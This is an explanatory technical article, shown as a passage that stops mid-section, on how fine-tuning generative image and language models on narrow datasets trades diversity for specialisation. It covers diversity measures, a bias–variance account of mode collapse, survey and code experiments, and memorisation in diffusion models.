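# Specialisation versus diversity when fine-tuning a generative model on a narrow dataset

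## What narrow fine-tuning does and how diversity is measured

A generative model is a neural network that produces new items, such as pictures or text, that resemble its training data. Developers usually start by training a large model, called the base model, on very broad data. Someone who wants a particular kind of output, such as drawings in one illustrator's style or replies in one company's tone, can then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on examples of that kind. A fine-tuning dataset is narrow when it is small, homogeneous or both, compared with what the base model can produce.

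Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset normally raises specialisation, meaning that the outputs match the dataset's style, subject or task more closely. It also tends to lower diversity, the degree to which outputs differ from one another. Part of that loss is intended, since a person who wants one illustrator's style doesn't need the others. But the tuned model's outputs may also vary less than the illustrator's work, or the model may reproduce the illustrator's drawings with small changes or lose the ability to draw things the dataset left out. Telling these outcomes apart takes care because common measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same set of outputs.

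### Three kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the noise, into an image. The discriminator D receives both real images x and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts D to increase E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where E stands for an average, and adjusts G to decrease it. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*, note that fine-tuning a GAN with this objective works well with more than about 1,000 images. With ten, the discriminator can memorise the images and so force the generator to reproduce them.

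A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to real images during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also give the network a written prompt, which influences every step. With the prompt and settings fixed, the picture depends on the random noise, which users control through a number called the seed. Diffusion models have no discriminator, but they can still copy training images. If the training set holds only a few pictures, steering the noise towards those pictures is an accurate solution to the training task.

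A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities during generation, so a fair comparison of two models' diversity has to account for it.

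### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that freezes the base weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights of one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

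W = W₀ + s·BA

The adapter rank, r, limits how complex the change can be, because BA can alter the layer's output in at most r independent directions. It also sets the size of the adapter. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 together have 65,536. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the base model.

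The number s is the adapter weight. Hu and colleagues scale BA by a constant during training. If BA includes that constant, s = 1 gives the trained model and s = 0 gives the base model. People who generate images with a finished adapter often choose s themselves, and *FouRA* (2024) reports that high values can make LoRA's images nearly identical.

### Counting effective choices

For a fixed prompt, the simplest measure of diversity is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent outputs match. If a model produces option i with probability pᵢ, C is the sum of pᵢ² over all options. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of options. Four equally likely options give C = 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If their probabilities are unequal, the effective number is lower.

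Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use C to compare a model with its target distribution, meaning the full range of outputs, with their frequencies, from which the fine-tuning examples are a sample. Their ratio is

R = C(model) / C(target)

When R = 1, the model and the target are equally varied. Above 1, the model's outputs repeat one another more than the target's do, which is mode collapse. Below 1, the model is more varied than its target, a condition called over-dispersion. A finite training sample can raise or lower R.

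Suppose a base model, given the prompt "a chair", draws chairs in four styles equally often. After fine-tuning on a furniture maker's catalogue in which 70% of the chairs are in one style and 10% are in each of the others, the model draws the main style 85% of the time.

| | Shares of the four styles | C | Effective number of styles (1/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 4 |
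| Dataset | 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Tuned model | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

The user asked for the fall from 4 effective styles to 1.9, but not the further fall to 1.4. The ratio R = 0.73/0.52 = 1.4 measures this further fall. Comparing the tuned model only with the base model would hide this distinction, because the whole drop from 4 to 1.4 would look like damage.

R compares amounts of variety regardless of which options supply it, so a model that drew 70% of its chairs in the wrong style would still score exactly 1. Squaring the shares also gives common options most of the influence on R. A model with shares of 70/15/15/0 has an R of only 1.03, even though it has lost one of the four styles.

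The example treats the style shares in the catalogue as the target shares, which is reasonable for a large catalogue. But a small dataset can miss a style entirely. Ten chairs drawn at random from the maker's whole output would have a 35% chance of including none in a given style that makes up 10% of that output.

### Narrowing, memorisation and forgetting

Intended narrowing is the loss of diversity needed to match the target, and excess narrowing is any further loss. If the target has four kinds of chair in shares of 70/10/10/10, a tuned model that draws them in the same shares shows only intended narrowing. A model that draws them in shares of 85/5/5/5 also shows excess narrowing, even if every chair it draws is a new design.

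Memorisation means producing near-copies of training examples, and it can occur even when a count of styles shows no narrowing. A model that returned photographs from the catalogue at random would keep the 70/10/10/10 shares and score R = 1 by style without producing anything new. The same model could score far above 1 if two chairs matched only when they shared a design, because the maker's possible designs outnumber those in the catalogue. R therefore depends on what counts as a match. Memorisation can also affect only a few items in an otherwise varied model. The experiments in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) induced memorisation by repeating chosen images in the training data, since copying by LoRA is otherwise relatively weak.

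Tests for memorisation compare outputs with the training set rather than with each other. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* uses SSCD, a similarity score from a network built to detect copied images. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) measures the correlation between each generated image and the closest training image. Copying is harder to define in text. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) applies a plagiarism detector that distinguishes verbatim copying, paraphrase, and the reuse of an idea in condensed or expanded form. A test for exact wording would miss the last two.

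Forgetting is the loss of abilities or knowledge outside the fine-tuning domain. The chair model might match the catalogue's shares perfectly but no longer be able to draw a dog, and no measurement on chairs would reveal this. Its chairs can also collapse into one style while its dogs stay as good as before. With LoRA, removing the adapter undoes the forgetting, because W₀ is intact, but it also removes the specialisation.

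### Measures for pictures and long texts

*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that diversity needs its own metrics, because a viewer can spot a blurred picture at once but can only notice missing variety across many outputs. Exact collisions are little help for images, since two generated pictures almost never match pixel for pixel. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also define C using a similarity between 0 and 1 instead of an exact match, which makes C the average similarity of two independent outputs.

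Most researchers work with the complement of this quantity, the average distance between outputs. They convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items lie close together, and then average the distance d over all pairs of n outputs:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

Average distance is easy to compute, but it rises little once diversity is high. Ten equally common and entirely dissimilar styles give an average distance of 0.90, and twenty give 0.95, although the effective number of styles has doubled.

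Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are), and built sequences of 10,000-item datasets in which only one of these changed. A good measure should rank the datasets in each sequence correctly. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct order fell to about half, and they advise against using it. Much of the research on fine-tuning reports this measure, and small differences in it deserve little weight.

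Diversity measures depend as much on the choice of embedding as on the formula. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding that responds to writing style, the measures could no longer rank texts by how varied their subjects were. Dombrowski and colleagues also found the usual image feature extractors inadequate for evaluating diversity.

The Vendi score avoids the flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the similarities between all n outputs into a matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, and take the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n:

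Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, the number of outputs, when all are completely dissimilar, so it too can be read as an effective number. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) links it to the Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices from ecology that includes 1/C and whose members differ in how much weight they give rare items. If similarity is 1 within a chair style and 0 between styles, a large sample from the dataset scores about 2.6 and one from the tuned model about 1.8, compared with 1.9 and 1.4 for 1/C. The Vendi score is more sensitive to rare items than 1/C. When one of the minor styles disappears and the shares become 70/15/15/0, the Vendi score drops by 11% and 1/C by 3%.

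The Vendi score doesn't need a reference dataset, which makes it convenient for narrow fine-tuning, where a good reference is often missing. For the same reason, it can't be used to distinguish useful variety from varied but worthless output, and Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a measure of quality.

Text poses a further problem because responses can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases between responses, alongside Distinct, a classifier-based measure that prioritises meaning. The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one it reports. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 language models through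 successive stages of fine-tuning. On a story-writing task, one model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories still scored as logically distinct on a third measure, which uses a classifier to count contradictions and entailments between outputs.

A drop in diversity is harmless when the lost outputs were mistakes, as when a base model gives sixteen different answers to a sum and the tuned model gives the right one sixteen times. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute embedding distance twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* applies the same idea to open-ended tasks, counting diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

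For images, the usual distance is LPIPS, which runs two pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and calibrated it on a large set of human judgements of similarity. LPIPS mostly reflects appearance, so *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) also reports an embedding distance meant to capture content. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusted the starting noise of a diffusion model to increase LPIPS. The pictures varied more in the features they already had, but a surfboard missing at the start stayed missing. With DreamSim, another perceptual distance, the same procedure sometimes raised the distance just by blurring one of the images, which added nothing a user would want.

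Intra-LPIPS adapts the measure to very small datasets. Ojha and colleagues generate 1,000 images, assign each to the training image it most resembles, average the LPIPS distance between pairs within each group, and then average over the groups. A model that only replicates its training images scores zero. Plain LPIPS would not detect this failure, because copies of ten different paintings are still far apart from one another. However, Intra-LPIPS weights every group equally, so it does not measure balance. A model with 900 of its 1,000 images assigned to one painting can score as well as a model whose images are spread evenly. Intra-LPIPS also does not measure realism. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Image Generation*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2022) track realism separately, with a classifier that estimates whether an image belongs to the target domain.

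Recall measures how much of a reference set a model covers. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) represents each generated image as a point in an embedding space, with a sphere around it that reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. It depends little on how often the model generates each style. The chair model at 85/5/5/5 still draws all four styles, so its recall could stay near 1 despite the excess narrowing.

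*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested almost this case with ten clusters of artificial data. Recall responded correctly when nine clusters disappeared one at a time, but failed when all nine became rarer together. Recall also failed the paper's checks for mode collapse and robustness to outliers. *Rarity Score* (2022) explains why outliers cause trouble. An isolated generated image has distant neighbours, so its sphere is huge and takes in real images that the model could never produce. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example, in which a "model" consisting of two training images, chosen to lie as far apart as possible, can score 1 on both recall and precision, the matching measure of realism.

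A more basic obstacle is that a ten-picture dataset is far smaller than the samples used for these measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and Räisä and colleagues found that many such measures still change with dataset size at around 10,000 samples. *GRADE* (2024) also points out that a reference set with the right diversity is hard to obtain in general. Ojha and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their ten training pictures from datasets of roughly 300 to 2,700 pictures and scoring the results against the whole dataset. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score that mixes realism and diversity, but warned that it would not reflect overfitting where data are limited.

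### One prompt and many prompts

All of these measures need a set of outputs, and what they measure depends on how researchers collect that set. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the diversity of the 16 outputs to a single prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a set of 500 outputs, one from each prompt. When they trained language models on human preferences, per-input diversity fell substantially and across-input diversity fell less.

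For images, *CuRe* (2025) similarly distinguishes variety among repeated pictures of one cultural artefact from variety across a category of artefacts. This distinction does not apply to GANs that take only noise as input, because they have no prompt.

A tuned chair model could fail on either count. It might always draw one chair for "a chair in a library" and another for "a chair by the sea". Its results would then vary between prompts but not between reruns of the same prompt. Or it might draw from the same 70/10/10/10 mixture for every prompt, even when the prompt names a style. Each prompt would then give varied results, but the user could no longer choose the style.

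## When a small sample makes a model less varied than its target

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a language model by design when the dataset is less varied than the model's earlier output. Suppose the target distribution gives option i the probability pᵢ and the model gives it qᵢ. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole target, is then

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The term H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the target, which does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model equals the target, and is thus exactly as varied.

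In the furniture example, where the target shares are 70/10/10/10, the lowest possible loss is 0.94 (with natural logarithms). The base model, which draws the four styles equally often, has a loss of 1.39, so training shifts probability towards the main style. The tuned model, at 85/5/5/5, has a loss of 1.01. This is above the minimum because the model has narrowed too far, and further training on the full target distribution would correct it. But developers only have a sample from that distribution, and the loss on a sample is lowest for a model that matches the sample.

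### Copying the frequencies of ten draws

Suppose a target has two outcomes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Its collision probability is C = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that sees ten independent draws and reproduces their frequencies has the lowest possible loss on those ten. Over many such samples, the frequencies average 0.7 and 0.3, but the average collision probability is higher than the target's. This is because an error towards concentration raises C by more than an equal error towards balance lowers it. A sample that splits 8 to 2 gives C = 0.68, which is 0.10 above the target, while one that splits 6 to 4 gives 0.52, which is only 0.06 below it.

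For a model that copies the frequencies of n draws, Skobelev and colleagues derive

E[C] = C(p) + (1 − C(p))/n

With ten draws this is 0.58 + 0.042 = 0.622, so R is about 1.07. That is an average over possible samples. A single sample of ten draws from this target has a 38% chance of producing a model that is too repetitive, a 34% chance of producing one that is too varied, and a 28% chance of producing one whose C exactly matches the target's.

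The same formula gives an expected R of 1 + (N − 1)/n, where N is the target's effective number of options, so more varied targets need more data. Ten draws from 100 equally likely options give an average R of 10.9. Here n counts only the examples relevant to one context, so a large dataset spread over many prompts can still have very few examples for each prompt.

### Variance, bias and alignment

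A neural network does not tabulate frequencies. It starts from the base model's probabilities, and an example for one prompt also changes its answers to others. Skobelev and colleagues therefore decompose the gap in a way that holds for any method of fitting. Imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times, each time with a new sample from the target and a new random seed. For a fixed context, the probability qᵢ varies from run to run around some mean, and the bias bᵢ is that mean minus pᵢ. The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so

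E[C(q)] = Σ Var(qᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ + bᵢ)²

Expanding the square and subtracting C(p) gives

E[C(q)] − C(p) = Σ Var(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

Dividing both sides by C(p) turns the left side into the expected value of R − 1.

The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only push towards mode collapse. Variance matters even when the runs are right on average, because a user samples from a single run, and the options that run overweights by chance recur throughout its output. The last term, the target–bias alignment, can have either sign. Since the model's probabilities and the target's both add up to 1, the biases add up to zero, so any probability the average run adds to some options is taken from others. If it is taken from options that are common in the target, the alignment is negative and can outweigh the other two terms. When the target's options are equally likely, the alignment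 is zero, so any error raises the expected C.

In the two-outcome example, the result depends on the base model. Fine-tuning can be crudely modelled as an equal average of the frequencies in the ten draws and the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives both outcomes 0.5, the resulting probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 on average, which is too varied. If the base model already leans heavily towards the common outcome, the result is not varied enough.

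| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of ten draws | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 1.07 |
| Averaged with a 50/50 base model | 0.0105 | 0.020 | −0.080 | 0.5305 | 0.91 |
| Averaged with a 95/5 base model | 0.0105 | 0.031 | +0.100 | 0.722 | 1.24 |

### Artificial languages with known probabilities

Estimating the three terms requires knowing the target exactly and repeating the training many times, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages. They trained 10,000 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on each language, using 100 random seeds at each of 100 sample sizes.

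The first language has 1,024 tokens, and the probabilities of the next token depend on the preceding 16. A typical context has effectively about 177 possible next tokens. The models had 6 million parameters and were trained from scratch. Before training they were far too varied, with an average R of 0.24. The samples ranged from 32,000 to one million sequences, and the alignment was negative at every size. With the smallest samples it outweighed the other terms, and the models were still too varied. Over most of the range, variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment, and the models repeated themselves more than the target does.

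For the second language, which has 50,000 tokens, the team first trained 28-million-parameter models to produce only the 32 most common tokens. This imitates a base model that already favours typical output, though the team concedes that it doesn't realistically represent pre-training. R started at about 5.2 and still averaged 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500 sequences, which looks like a failure to move away from the starting point.

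The decomposition shows instead that the runs at 500 sequences had concentrated on different tokens. The alignment had already turned negative at that size, while variance alone added about 3.9 to R. Averaging the probabilities of all 100 runs would remove the variance and leave an R of roughly 0.6, so the runs were too varied as a group even though each was far too narrow. The alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

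The direction of the bias before fine-tuning therefore did not determine its direction afterwards, so a base model's outputs don't reliably predict how fine-tuning on a few hundred examples will change it.

### An upper limit on the gap

The decomposition explains which way the gap goes but doesn't limit its size. For that, Skobelev and colleagues prove that for any model q and target p,

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

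The proof uses the fact that C is the average, over pairs of independent outputs, of a score that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The averages of such a score under two distributions of pairs differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Because the two outputs in a pair are independent, the divergence between the pair distributions is 2·KL(p‖q), so C changes by at most √KL(p‖q). The same argument works for any similarity score between 0 and 1.

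KL(p‖q) is also the amount by which the model's loss on the full target exceeds the minimum. In the furniture example the excess is 0.07, so the gap in C can be at most 0.27, and the actual gap is 0.21. A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore have a collision probability close to the target's.

This limit on R is loose when the target is very varied. With 100 equally likely options, C(p) is only 0.01, so an excess loss of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1 in C and an R as high as 11. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will reach a low loss on the target, which depends on the data, the model and the training.

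### Opinion surveys

Skobelev and colleagues next fine-tuned four released models (two Google Gemma and two Alibaba Qwen, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters) on answers to three large opinion surveys. The General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) cover the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS) covers many countries. Every prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a question with lettered options. The team read the model's probability for each letter directly, which avoids sampling noise, and compared C with the share of pairs of real respondents with those characteristics who gave the same answer.

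The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and were trained on samples ranging from about ten examples to the whole training pool, which for the GSS held 4.7 million answers. The table gives the median R before fine-tuning, the highest median at any sample size, and the median after training on all the data.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 / 1.95 / 1.00 | 2.42 / 1.92 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 1.95 / 0.99 |
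| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 / 2.19 / 1.01 | 2.92 / 2.72 / 1.01 | 2.53 / 2.43 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 / 1.18 / 1.00 | 2.02 / 1.76 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 1.97 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 / 2.22 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 1.39 / 1.02 | 1.10 / 1.34 / 1.01 |

Three of the four models began with an R between 1.61 and 2.92, and fine-tuning made them more varied. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had a median R within 10% of 1. The GSS test alone covered 18,270 combinations of question and group, far more than 3,000, so the models must have carried information from one group or question to another rather than tabulating frequencies for each combination.

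Qwen3.5-2B shows the risk of fine-tuning on a small dataset. It started with almost exactly the right diversity on the GSS, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its R to 2.22, leaving it with less than half of its original effective number of answers. This fits the pattern in *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes overfitting and poorly calibrated probabilities as common results of fine-tuning on small datasets. However, the survey experiment can't separate variance from bias, because that would take repeated runs.

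Models could have a median R of 1 and still favour very different answers from people, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. The median distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning to between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. The main comparison included people whose answers were in the training data, but the median R was still between 1.01 and 1.05 when the models were compared only with respondents held out from training.

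Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, provide independent support from a task whose target is known exactly. They asked 12 models for a single random number from a stated distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. One of their two training methods was ordinary cross-entropy training on numbers drawn from that distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others, including one with four separate peaks, unlike anything in the training set. After training, a measure of the distance between the models' numbers and the target fell by a median factor of two to four.

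The other method trained on the full set of target probabilities instead of individual draws. It needed about a tenth as many training updates, although the two methods performed alike with the same number of updates. This method can't be used for most narrow datasets because nobody knows the target probabilities.

### Computer programs

The survey answers are single letters. To test longer outputs, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs that contest judges had accepted, taken from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so the team compared their structure. They converted each program into a tree, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names, and counted the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. Two trees of 34 nodes that differ by two edits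 have a similarity of 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems. The medians below use only problems for which a model produced at least two readable programs both before and after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

| Model | R before | R after | Readable programs before | Readable programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
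| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

All four medians moved closer to 1, some from above and some from below, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. The change for gemma-2-2b-it is tiny. Most of what Qwen3.5-4B wrote before fine-tuning wasn't valid Python, perhaps partly because its default settings made it write out its reasoning first, and its comparison covers only 986 problems. The clearest case is gemma-3-4b-it, which wrote readable programs throughout and whose median fell from 1.64 to 0.97.

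CodeNet is also far from narrow. It has about 1.8 million accepted Python submissions for some 3,100 problems, or nearly 600 per problem, and the team tested the models on problems that also appeared in training.

### Questions outside the training data

Two other survey studies tested models on questions absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions from a yearly survey of the Baltimore area in the role of 1,271 earlier respondents. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered the real survey. On a common scale, the average variance of the answers was 0.10 among people and 0.06 for the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on an earlier year's survey helped the model predict which questions would draw the most varied answers, raising the rank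 correlation from 0.31 to about 0.44, but its answers still varied less than people's.

A statistical test also found differences between the fine-tuned models' answers and people's on at least 21 of the 22 questions, although with samples of more than a thousand such a test detects even fairly small ones. The near-perfect medians that Skobelev and colleagues measured on questions from the training data may therefore not hold for new questions.

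Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, seems to find the opposite of Skobelev and colleagues using the same World Values Survey. Ziaei fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested it on six other questions. The standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human figure to 68%.

Much of the conflict comes from how Ziaei collected the answers. The model always gave its single most likely answer for each described person. If it correctly assigned a 70% chance to "agree" and 30% to "disagree" for people like that, it would still answer "agree" every time, and the disagreement would be missing from its answers. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor that gave each described person the average answer for people of that description would keep only 31% of the human spread. The spread can therefore fall while the model's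 estimates of the population improve, and in this case a measure of the distance between the model's answers and people's also fell, from 1.01 to 0.89. Ziaei tried random sampling, which barely restored the spread, but only on models trained with direct preference optimisation, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. That test still needs to be run on the version trained with ordinary SFT.

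Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy for a model that is too narrow, flattens the probabilities but can't change their order, as Skobelev and colleagues prove. Suppose a model gives six options probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, while the target gives the first and last options 0.30 each. Some temperature gives the model the same effective number of options as the target, but the last option remains the least likely at every temperature.

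### Long outputs

It is much less certain that these results apply to stories or essays. The KL divergence of a complete response is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a model's excess loss is 0.01 per token, the bound on the gap in C is 0.1 for a one-token answer. For a 100-token response the bound is 1, which is uninformative because C always lies between 0 and 1. Skobelev and colleagues did not estimate this divergence for the CodeNet programs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there, and any conclusions must rest on the measured values of R alone.

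Small errors can also compound. In an idealised case from Skobelev and colleagues, each step has 100 equally likely continuations and the model copies the frequencies of 1,000 examples. R is then 1.099 at each step, but about 112 after 50 steps. Real networks share information between contexts, so this figure is only an illustration.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related loss of variety that occurs during generation. Many programs discard unlikely tokens to keep the text sensible. The researchers found that language models often rank sensible tokens below senseless ones, so a cut-off that removes the senseless tokens also removes some sensible ones. If 5% of the sensible tokens were lost at each of 50 steps, the model would be able to generate only about 8% of the good responses.

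Errors in long texts can also make a model more varied than its target. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that this happens to base models because one odd token leads to more. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones had almost the same problem on ordinary text but did better on code. The researchers attribute this to the very long tail of rare words and ideas in text, since a bigger dataset keeps adding new ones that appear only once. At the rate their theory predicts for one set of stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. A narrow dataset may have a shorter tail, which would make its target easier to learn, but they did not test fine-tuning on one.

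### A narrow target stays narrow

More data brings a model closer to the population its examples come from, without necessarily preserving any of the base model's variety. A million chairs from the furniture maker would teach a model to draw 1.9 effective styles instead of 4, with R equal to 1. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes a fall in diversity to neglected rare patterns and forgetting. This fall therefore does not necessarily contradict the convergence that Skobelev and colleagues found.

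The way people prepare a dataset can narrow the target before training begins. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compared training on each group's full distribution of survey answers with training on only its most common answer. Training on only the most common answer was substantially worse at capturing the range of opinion within a group. Collecting more answers would not have helped, because the target had a single answer per group. Similarly, a model trained on someone's twenty favourite pictures from an illustrator's work gets no information about the rest.

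The choice of training method can have the same effect. Skobelev and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on a reward or on preferences, the best model under that objective generally differs from the human population. Even unlimited data would not close any resulting gap.

A low loss on the fine-tuning data does not rule out forgetting, because it constrains the model only for prompts like those in the data.

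## How the number and variety of training images decide between copying and new images

A language model with the lowest possible loss on ten draws reproduces the frequencies of those draws. The effect is more drastic in a diffusion model, which can only generate its training images if it reaches the lowest possible loss on them. Diffusion models produce new images when training stops short of that minimum or when the network can't represent it. How long a model trains before it starts copying depends heavily on the number of training images, and there is some evidence that it also depends on how varied they are.

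### Why a perfect fit reproduces the training images

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy picture x = a·xᵢ + σ·ε, where xᵢ is a training image and the numbers a and σ set the proportions. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, since subtracting one from x leaves the other. Several training images could have produced the same x with different noise, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of them:

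D(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − a·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − a·xᵢ‖² is the squared difference between the noisy picture and the scaled training image, added up over all pixels. The weights sum to 1. Theorists usually work with the score, (a·D(x) − x)/σ², which is the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture rises fastest. When D averages over a finite training set, they call this score the empirical score.

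Suppose there are two training images, A and B, and the squared difference between x and A is 10 less than between x and B. When σ² is 100, A has a weight of 51%, so D(x) is almost an even blend of the two. When σ² is 5, A's weight is 73%, and when σ² is 1, it is 99.3%, so D(x) is practically A.

Generation starts from pure noise instead of a training image, but it uses the same formula. By chance, the picture is slightly closer to one training image than to the others. That image's weight grows as the noise falls, and the last steps turn the picture into a copy of it. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) compare the calculation to guessing which training image lies under the noise, which is too easy when little noise is left.

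Adding training images makes it only slightly harder to identify which one a noisy picture came from. Hunt and colleagues show that copying begins once the noisy picture contains more information about its source than the logarithm of the number of training images. Identifying one image among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one among a million about 20. A model that followed the empirical score exactly would avoid copying only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

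Real networks produce new pictures from far smaller sets, so they can't be following the empirical score. Hunt and colleagues studied a version of the formula in which each pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy picture around it. Many training images may contain a similar patch, and different parts of the picture can follow different images. This version predicted the individual pictures that networks early in training generated from the same noise, accounting for roughly 85% to 93% of the variation in a typical picture. The agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training set and then slowly declined.

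### Good pictures first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long a network takes to start copying. They trained diffusion models from scratch on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, converted to greyscale and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images, and the main network had 4 million parameters.

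At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and found the two training images nearest to each one. A picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A new face is usually about equally far from both, whereas a copy is much closer to one image than to any other.

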